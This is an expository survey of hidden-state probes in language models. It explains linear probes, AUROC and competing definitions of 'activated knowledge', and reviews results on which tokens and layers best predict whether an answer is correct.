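# Hidden-state probes on response tokens as measures of activated knowledge in language models

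## Hidden states, response tokens and linear probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training stores a great deal of factual information in the network's weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information that a user puts in the prompt. Any one answer draws on only a little of it, and the part that the model uses for a particular response is called activated knowledge. Researchers try to estimate activated knowledge with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the numbers that the network computes as it processes an answer. The label is most often whether the answer is correct. The term "activated knowledge" has competing meanings, and most experiments measured something close to it, so interpreting any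 result requires knowing which label the researchers used and which tokens they probed.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name is split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

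The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state of token t at layer ℓ. Each layer then performs an addition:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

The term *a* comes from attention, the part of the layer that gathers information from other positions in the text. The term *m* comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Llama 2 7B, a model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A twenty-token answer therefore has 640 hidden states that a researcher could probe.

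The model converts the last layer's hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives next-token probabilities. The model then picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats.

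When these models compute the hidden state for a token, a mask sets the attention weight on every later token to zero. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the response is "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The hidden state at "Hartford" can depend on the question and on every earlier word of the response. The hidden state at the question mark depends only on the question, so it is the same whether the model goes on to write "Hartford" or "New Haven", and a probe there has to give the right answer and the wrong one the same score. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to probes on prompt tokens. Such a probe can still estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly.

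The model selects "Hartford" using probabilities computed from the hidden state at the preceding token, "is". It computes the hidden state at "Hartford" only after that selection, and uses it to predict the next token. A probe on the answer token therefore measures how the model processes an answer that is already in the text. Which position works best for probing has to be tested.

### Generated and supplied answers

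A model can generate an answer, or a researcher can write one and feed it through the model as if the model had produced it. The second kind is called a supplied answer.

Supplied answers let researchers test responses that the model rarely or never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each question and still had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of the questions on average. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces parametric knowledge from training data to model outputs, uses supplied answers for multiple-choice questions. Its classifier scores each choice at the final token of the question joined to that choice, and the highest-scoring choice counts as the prediction.

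The hidden states for identical text are the same whether the model generated the answer or a researcher supplied it, because the model runs the same computation on the same tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model typically has no explicit means of distinguishing its own tokens from a third party's. But the mix of answers differs. A model's own errors are answers to which it gave a fair probability, whereas a researcher's false answers may be absurd and easy to spot. The scores also need to be interpreted differently, because the score on a supplied answer reflects what the model computes when it reads that answer, and this may involve knowledge that the model doesn't use when it answers unaided.

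### How a stored fact reaches the answer

If a probe is to detect the use of stored knowledge, it helps to know where in the network that use takes place. The standard account comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". The prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, summarise the account as three stages:

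1. Early layers enrich the subject's representation with facts about the subject.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the position where the model predicts the answer.
3. Upper layers extract the one attribute that the prompt calls for.

Geva and colleagues divide the process slightly differently. In their second step, information about the relation reaches the last position, and they include the transfer of subject information in the extraction step.

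They tested each part by disrupting it. For enrichment, they converted the hidden state at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary words. In the middle-to-upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, the list included "NFL" and "quarterback". Zeroing the early MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

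Blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens across a window of middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation, cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position thus receives the relation first and the subject's information afterwards.

Extraction was the least uniform step. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the attention update at some layer pointed to the token that the model went on to predict. MLP updates did so in 31.3%. Attention did more than copy the attribute, because the correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state at the layers where extraction happened.

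These experiments covered two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and only queries that the models answered correctly, so they do not show what happens when a model makes an error. Later work has kept the general outline of this account but complicated the details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls it the "canonical picture". *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model it tested, the early layers at the subject and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. But in Qwen-type models, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), factual associations are located more in attention than in the MLPs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that the enrichment stage has backups and skips some layers. For facts that change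 with the date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identified a second route, which carries the date to the last position without passing through the subject.

A probe at one layer and one token therefore samples only part of a process spread over many layers and tokens. In a full-sentence response, the extraction happens at a response token, such as the "is" before "Hartford", although much of the enrichment may have happened at prompt tokens.

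### The linear probe and AUROC

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "probe" for a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer of a network. Training changes the probe's weights but not the network's. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

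For a yes-or-no label, the linear probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible.

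Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose training the probe has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and a language model has named the capitals of four places. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut: Hartford | correct | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Australia: Canberra | correct | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
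| Turkey: Istanbul | wrong | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Switzerland: Zurich | wrong | (0, 1) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. With two correct and two wrong responses, there are four pairs. Hartford scores higher than both Istanbul and Zurich, while Canberra scores higher than Zurich but lower than Istanbul. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

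AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the responses. If b changed from −1 to 2, every p would rise above 0.5, and a cut-off at 0.5 would classify all four responses as correct. Accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%, but the AUROC would still be 0.75. Some papers report accuracy and others report AUROC, and the two can differ widely for the same probe.

Each pair in the toy example contains answers to different questions, so a probe could get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

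A good score shows that a straight boundary separates the labelled groups at that layer, but not that the network uses that boundary. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random first layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can also do better at a deeper layer without that layer holding more information, since no layer can add information about the input that earlier layers lacked. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block because the deeper layers had put information already in the input into a form that a linear classifier could use.

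### Early results on language models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked in 2022 whether a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. They added a small output layer to the model and trained it to predict that target from the last token of the question.

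With a 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from the same dataset. The same classifier transferred unevenly to other tasks, scoring 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853.

P(IK) is a precursor of the response-token probe but differs in two ways. It reads from a prompt token, so it has no information about the answer given. Training also changed the whole model, not just the added layer, so the result does not show what a probe would find in the original hidden states. The label is also looser than "knows the fact". Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the counterexample of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model picking integers at random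 would get right about three times in four. P(IK) also rose when they put a relevant document in the prompt, which suggests that it tracks whether the model can answer from any source, including its weights and the prompt.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) read a model's hidden states at the end of a statement, without changing the model. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They fed each sentence through the model and trained a classifier, SAPLMA, on the hidden states to predict whether the sentence was true. SAPLMA was a small network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. They always tested it on a topic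 left out of its training.

At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and prompting it for a verdict gave about 54% accuracy. Llama 2's results ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements, and Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the training data contained more about cities.

Those sentences were all supplied to the model, but Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7b write 245 statements of its own, which human judges checked. Accuracy at the best layer fell to 64%, with an AUROC of 0.76. Accuracy was low relative to AUROC because of the bias problem from the toy example. The classifier labelled about 70% of the statements true, when just under half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

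Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced these figures and established from the code that the classifier read the last token, which the original paper had not specified. As a harder test, they had both models answer TriviaQA questions ten times each, kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time, and trained the same kind of classifier on those answers. Average accuracy was between 55% and 60% for both models at every layer they tried. Telling easy questions from hard ones does not help a classifier on this set, and the model was reasonably likely to write each of the false answers itself. The original method had done much better on falsehoods that researchers had made by shuffling a table.

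## What it means for knowledge to be activated

Suppose someone asks a language model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the model answers "The Smiths" when the right answer is Oasis. The model may never have learned the right answer, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. A right answer is ambiguous too, since the model could have guessed it or copied it from a document in the prompt. Activation concerns how the model gets from its weights to its text, and labeling the answer "correct" or "incorrect" captures only the result.

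### Five quantities

A fact can be stored in the model's weights, and it can be accessible, meaning that some prompt gets the model to produce it. The model can also use the fact to compute a particular response, the response can state the fact, and the response as a whole can be correct. Each of these can be true without the next, as some invented cases about the Boardwalk fact show.

| What holds | What fails | Case |
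|---|---|---|
| Stored | Accessible | Training left the fact in the weights, but no prompt gets the model to produce it. |
| Accessible | Used | The model answers "Oasis" to a reworded question and "The Smiths" to this one. |
| Used | Stated | Asked who sang for the band that first played at the Boardwalk, the model retrieves Oasis on the way and answers only "Liam Gallagher". |
| Stated | Correct | The model answers "Oasis, in 1985". The band is right and the date is wrong. |

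If the prompt contains an article about Oasis, the model can also state a fact from the article correctly without using its own stored copy. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether an answer came from the prompt or from stored knowledge. It also reports that a model can use the right source and still answer incorrectly.

Activated knowledge corresponds to use, which is the hardest of the five to label. A researcher can label what a response states by reading it, and its correctness by comparing it with a reference answer. Labeling accessibility requires questioning the model repeatedly. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) counts a question as unknown if none of eight sampled answers is correct. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of up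 to 0.953. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses probes, but to predict a model's accuracy across questions about an entity. Neither paper's probes read response tokens, so they concern what the model could recall.

Labelling knowledge as stored in a model requires at least a record of the model's training data. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) has labels based on such a record ("shown", "unshown" and "mixed"). Even these labels describe only exposure, and a model can fail to retain what it was shown.

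The use of knowledge leaves no comparable record, so researchers have to infer it. A probe's name is a poor guide to what it tracks, because several probes can be trained on the same hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a "knowledge probe" trained to predict the right option and a "prediction probe" trained to predict the option that the model chose. The knowledge probe was right more often than the model, and the prediction probe often exceeded 90% accuracy, so the hidden states carried both the correct answer and the model's differing choice. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) similarly uses one probe for the model's knowledge of whether a mathematics problem is solvable and another for what its output states about this. The two probes' weights point in different directions.

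### Storage and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall using only the models' answers, which let them include commercial models with closed weights. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, which they call encoding, they gave a model the source article up to the point where the answer appears. They used two tasks, completing the sentence and answering a question placed at the end of the passage. They sampled eight responses to each task and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses were right on either task.

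The recall test used four questions, asked without the passage. Two followed the direction of the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). A model counts as knowing the fact only if a majority of its answers to each of the four questions are correct.

The study tested 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could generate reasoning before answering. These figures are higher than a normal error rate would be, because the four-question rule counts a fact as not recalled if a model answers perfectly in one direction but fails in the other. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice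 form, so the link was available in both directions, but the models failed to produce the answer.

Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

For frontier models, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing, but smaller models store fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that 85% of the facts were not stored in the 1-billion-parameter model and 23% were not stored in the 27-billion one. Azaria and Mitchell, like Gekhman and colleagues, trained their probes on models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, where missing facts and failed recall are probably both common. A probe trained on correctness gives both kinds of error the same label. To tell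 whether a low score means the fact is missing or stored but not recalled, a researcher would have to run a storage test on the same facts.

That storage test, though, measures access under very favourable conditions, and Calderon and colleagues inferred storage from it. The test is itself a prompt, with a passage averaging 116 words, and a model could sometimes infer the answer from the passage. They reduced this problem by trying to exclude guessable facts and allowing no reasoning during the test. A model that fails the test may still have stored the fact, because some other passage might have worked.

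### Access under some rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a fact as accessible if rewording the question, changing the instruction or changing the decoding settings can get the correct answer without adding information. They tried 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if the original prompt gets a wrong answer but any variant gets the right one, and a confabulation if every variant gets a confident wrong answer. A third label covers questions that the model never answers correctly but sometimes expresses uncertainty about.

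These labels depend on which variants the researcher tries. Adding variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper bound on how much knowledge is inaccessible. In practice, the labels stabilize fairly quickly. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

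Requiring only one success is a lenient test of access. For the median semantic illusion, the Gemma model answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and the Llama model on 13%. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases leaked answers and found that, by their measure, the rewordings added almost no information, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses. A model that guesses right 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, would succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 79% of the time.

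The two behavioural definitions can therefore give different results for the same fact. If a model names Oasis in response to three of 30 paraphrases, Kim and colleagues count the fact as accessible, while Calderon and colleagues would very likely record a recall failure.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues needed a definition that would apply equally to output probabilities and to hidden states, so that they could compare the two. Theirs starts from a question q, some correct answers, some plausible incorrect ones, and any function S that scores an answer using information from the model:

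K(q; S) = (number of correct–incorrect pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of correct–incorrect pairs)

The full definition averages this over all wordings of the question, although their experiments used only one. They also define a stricter quantity, K*, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

For example, the Boardwalk question with two correct answers and three incorrect ones gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The scores below are invented. One column shows the probability that the model would generate each answer, and the other shows the score from a probe on the hidden states.

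| Answer | Label | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | correct | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| The band Oasis | correct | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| The Smiths | incorrect | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Blur | incorrect | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pulp | incorrect | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Output probability ranks "Oasis" above Blur and Pulp but below The Smiths, and ranks "The band Oasis" above only Pulp. Three of the six pairs are in the right order, so K = 0.5. The probe score ranks "Oasis" above all three incorrect answers and "The band Oasis" above two of them, so K = 5/6, or about 0.83. K* is 0 in both columns because each has at least one pair in the wrong order. Ties count as failures.

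On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its internal computations gives a higher average K over a set of facts than every score based on output probabilities, by a margin too large to be chance. Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few of the possible output-based scores, and the probe outperformed each one they tested.

K has an important advantage over a true-or-false label because ranking every candidate answer to the same question is much harder without the relevant fact. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a classifier can succeed on single statements by detecting uncertainty, and that it can reject "The Smiths" without knowing that the answer is Oasis.

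But K describes how several answers are ranked, and a single response has only one score. In a case from the same paper, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Two of its candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the others, so K was 1, yet it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" a score of only 0.080. Treating 0.080 as the amount of knowledge behind the answer "Volvo" would lead to the conclusion that there was almost none, despite the perfect ranking.

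K is also a poor measure of whether a model uses its knowledge. Because it includes answers supplied to the model, it can equal 1 for a question that the model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts.

### Activation as a change from failure to success

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, define activation itself, and they do it with an experiment on the input. A frozen model M receives a question q and a context c of up to ten retrieved facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and the researchers remove any triple that contains the answer. A second model reads the same input and writes some further triples, I. Activation succeeds when

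M(q, c) ≠ a\* and M(q, c ∪ I) = a\*

where a\* is the correct answer. The second model is a copy of the first that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the frozen model reached the right answer. They call the method VAKE.

On three sets of questions that require chaining facts, the added triples raised average accuracy from 24.4% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.4% to 33.2% for Qwen3-8B. The best competing methods without trained reasoning reached 28.9% and 31.0%, respectively. On one of the sets, the researchers also removed the retrieved facts. Triples from the trained copy then gave 30.0% accuracy, against 24.2% for triples from the untrained model, so the gain did not depend on retrieved text. In a second stage, they trained the model to reason to an answer without writing triples, which gave average accuracies of 33.1% and 34.5%, compared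 with 27.1% and 32.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ying and colleagues attribute the gains to parametric knowledge, mainly because a GPT-4o judge found that between 80% and 96% of the added triples could not be derived from the retrieved ones. This is good evidence that the model did not copy those triples, but weaker evidence that it recalled them, because the judge attributed every underivable triple to the model's parameters, including any the model invented. The definition also allows an added triple to contain the answer.

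The definition also fits a response-token probe badly. The second model produces the facts from its weights, but the frozen model that gives the final answer gets them from its prompt. In the cases that Ying and colleagues count as successful activation, a probe on the frozen model's response would therefore be applied to an answer that drew on supplied text.

### Signs of use inside the model

Many studies treat a fact as retrieved once a probe can read it from a hidden state. For example, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses a "fact probe" to predict an entity's attribute from the entity's token in the question, and a separate "answer probe" at the question's last token. It treats high accuracy on the fact probe as successful retrieval, but that accuracy does not show whether the model goes on to use the information.

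Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tested this with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They paired countries from different continents and compared the hidden states at the end of each question. They removed the part of the difference that encoded the continent and kept a part that specified which country the question was about. They then flipped that part to the other country's side and ran the remaining layers, using random changes of equal size as a control. In Qwen-2.5-3B, this country information was readable in early layers, but flipping it there had no detectable effect on the answer. Somewhat later, while the continent information was still forming, flipping it changed both the continent information and the answer. The pattern was less clear in Gemma, and Llama had no sustained range of layers in which flipping worked. A probe at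 an early layer could score well on information that was not yet influencing the answer.

A model can also answer incorrectly when the correct answer is readable from its hidden states. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the last prompt position, from which the model selects the first answer token. They called the correct token readable if, in the intermediate layers, it outscored up to eight decoys taken from other answers to the same kind of question. In a substantial fraction of failures across eight models, three different decoding methods could read the correct token, but its logit at the output was lower than that of the strongest alternative. When they raised the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers, most failures in most of the models began with the right token, though most of the full answers were still wrong. Ruscio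 and Thompson also warn that reasonable probes give different results about which facts count as available, so they claim only that a named method can decode the token.

*LLM Microscope* (2025) and *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) both adopt the Parametric Knowledge Score, an untrained measure intended to capture the use of knowledge directly. Applying the model's output layer to the hidden states just before and just after an MLP gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary. The score is the divergence between them, which is zero if the MLP changes nothing. The 2026 version averages this over all the response tokens and uses only the last tenth of the layers. A large value is supposed to mean that the answer relied on memorised information.

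That interpretation assumes that facts enter the answer through the MLPs. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2, attention carried the predicted attribute more often than the MLPs did, so the score could be low even when the model retrieves a fact. A high score does not necessarily mean accurate recall either. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports a related signal, taken from a span of MLP layers while three models generated text. The signal was high at names, numbers and answers and close to zero at function words, as a measure of factual recall should be, but abnormal spikes were more frequent at hallucinated tokens than at others.

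### The phrase "activated knowledge"

No published study appears to use "activated knowledge" as the name of a probe score. Ying and colleagues use the phrase for the text triples that their trained model generates. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) defines "activated knowledge neurons" as units inside the MLPs whose value is above zero for more than 20% of the subjects inserted into a prompt template. That definition applies to individual units and involves no trained classifier.

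The nearest match is knowledge retention, a measure from *LUMOS*. *LUMOS* trains a linear probe on the last-token hidden states of one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, then averages the probe's scores on the correct answers in the test set. An uninformative probe should average about 0.5 on questions like those it was trained on, so a much higher average suggests that the hidden states carry information about correctness. On other kinds of questions, however, all the scores can shift up or down together, and detecting this requires a comparison with incorrect answers, which K includes and knowledge retention does not. Like K, knowledge retention is computed from supplied answers, so it too provides little evidence about whether the model uses what it knows.

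## Which tokens and layers the probe reads

A linear probe reads one hidden state or an average of several, and even a short response produces hundreds. The choice of hidden state can greatly change the result. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Mistral-7b-instruct had answered TriviaQA questions correctly. Using the same model, responses and labels, they got an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer within it.

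### What a hidden state can contain at each position

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its position limits what its hidden state can reflect. For example, a model might answer the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

| Position | Can reflect | Cannot reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Last subject token in the question ("Connecticut") | The subject and the words before it | Later words of the question, or the response |
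| Last prompt token | The whole question, and how likely the model is to get it right | Which answer the model draws, if it samples |
| First response token ("The") | The question and the opening word | The answer, unless the response starts with it |
| Exact answer tokens ("Hartford") | The question, the response so far and the answer | Later text; and, at the first token of a longer answer, the rest of that answer |
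| Last response token ("city") | The whole question and response | Nothing in the text is out of reach |
| Average over the response | A blend of all the response tokens | Which token contributed what |

Papers, including *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), often abbreviate the names of two token positions. TBG ("to-be-generated") is the last token of the prompt, and SLT is the second-last token of the response.

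The hidden state at the last response token can draw on the whole prompt and response, but the model does not necessarily encode the answer's correctness there in a form that a linear probe can use.

Even at the exact answer tokens, the hidden state sometimes depends little on the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested this in 12 models with probes trained to detect wrong answers. They stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction flipped. Some predictions flipped, while others hardly changed. The predictions that hardly changed were also mostly stable when the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone, so for those responses the probe was relying on the answer text. The model was less accurate on these responses, which tended to concern less popular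 entities. A probe's score at "Hartford" may therefore reflect how well the answer fits the question, or only the answer text itself.

### The token and layer map

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. Three depend mainly on parametric knowledge: TriviaQA, HotpotQA without its supporting documents, and a set of questions about film casts. The others include arithmetic, pronoun resolution, film-review sentiment and questions with a source document in the prompt. The models generated free-form answers with greedy decoding. The researchers labelled each answer by whether it matched the reference, and dropped refusals. At each token position, they trained a logistic regression on every layer and kept the layer that did best on validation data. They used the MLP output rather than the full hidden state, after preliminary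 tests showed no significant difference between the two.

They define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In practice, they found them in one of three ways:

1. If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules locate the answer.
2. For open questions, a search looks for the reference answer in the response.
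3. If the search fails, Mistral-7b-instruct gets up to five attempts to copy out the short answer. The copied text has to appear word for word in the response, and the researchers discard the question if no attempt succeeds.

On open questions, this procedure finds most correct answers by string search and most wrong ones by asking a model. If the two methods tend to place the start or end of the answer differently, the probe could use that difference to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Alternatively, a model can extract both kinds of answer without the reference answer. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each of the four models successfully extracted 95–99% of the answers from its own output.

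These are the AUROC figures for Mistral-7b-instruct on five of the datasets:

| Position | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Film casts | HotpotQA with documents | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Token after the answer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Second-last response token | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
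| Last response token | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last exact answer token beat the end of the question and both final positions in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and lost in three. Two of the losses were on film casts. The third was the base Mistral model on a sentence-inference task, where the end of the question scored 0.88 and the exact answer token 0.84. Some of the wins were very small, such as 0.84 against 0.83 for the last token in the base Mistral model on TriviaQA.

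Orgad and colleagues plotted AUROC for every token and layer and found the same pattern in most datasets and models. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again towards the end, though not to its peak. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. An informal explanation for the fade is that the model is only continuing the sentence when it writes "The capital of Connecticut is", and those words would be the same before a right or a wrong answer. "Hartford" is the first word that makes the text right or wrong.

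Decoding was greedy, so the prompt determined each response and whether it would be correct. The lower score at the end of the question therefore can't be due to random sampling of answers. Either that token's hidden state lacked the information, or the information was not yet in a form that a linear probe could use.

### Estimating knowledge before there is a response

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) probes an entity's name without asking a question. Its method, KEEN, gives the model a text such as "This document describes Napoleon". It takes the hidden states of the name's last token at three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way up the model, then rescales and averages them. The probe is again a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, but it predicts a proportion.

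They trained it on two tasks:

- **Question answering.** The target is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. The data covered 3,472 entities, with about five questions each.
- **Open-ended writing.** The target is the share of claims in a model-written biography that the person's Wikipedia page supports.

On entities left out of training, KEEN's scores correlated with question accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, and with biography accuracy at 0.66 to 0.77 across two. The entity's Wikipedia page views, a measure of popularity, correlated with question accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN's scores account for roughly 34–46% of the variation in question accuracy (the square of the correlations), which is a lot for a probe that reads only a name. A probe trained on the questions also predicted biography accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.6.

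KEEN can't identify which individual facts a model knows. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name the military academy he attended.

To test what kind of knowledge the score measures, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities, and kept the probe trained on the original model. Average accuracy on the target entities rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, as often happens when fine-tuning makes a model forget, but the KEEN scores for those entities barely changed.

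The scores could have been wrong, or the model could still have had the knowledge without using it in its answers. To find out, Gottesman and Geva picked 85 of the other entities whose accuracy had dropped, from 0.50 to 0.24 on average, while their KEEN scores had not (0.46 before, 0.49 after). They copied the subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-last layer, skipping most of the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its original level, so the information had survived and the later layers were failing to use it. A score at the subject can therefore stay high when the model no longer uses what it has stored. The result doesn't show how often this happens, because they chose only entities whose accuracy had fallen while their scores had not.

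The last prompt token allows a more specific prediction. In *Token Knowledge*, Wang, Song and Ge (2025) put a candidate word in the prompt and trained a probe to predict whether the word would appear in the model's 20-token response. On facts left out of training, a probe on a middle layer was right 91–99% of the time across eight models. But the negative examples were random words that the response didn't contain, so the probe could often be right just by detecting whether a word suits the topic. The label also records only whether the model writes the word, whether or not it is correct.

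### Available knowledge and the sampled answer

When a model samples its answers, even a perfect probe on the prompt is limited in how well it can predict whether an answer will be correct. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with a 90% chance that a sampled answer is correct, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. A perfect probe estimates these probabilities exactly, so it scores every easy question 0.9 and every hard one 0.3. Easy questions supply 75% of the correct answers, and hard questions supply 87.5% of the wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer therefore has the higher score about 66% of the time, and the scores are tied about 31% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.81.

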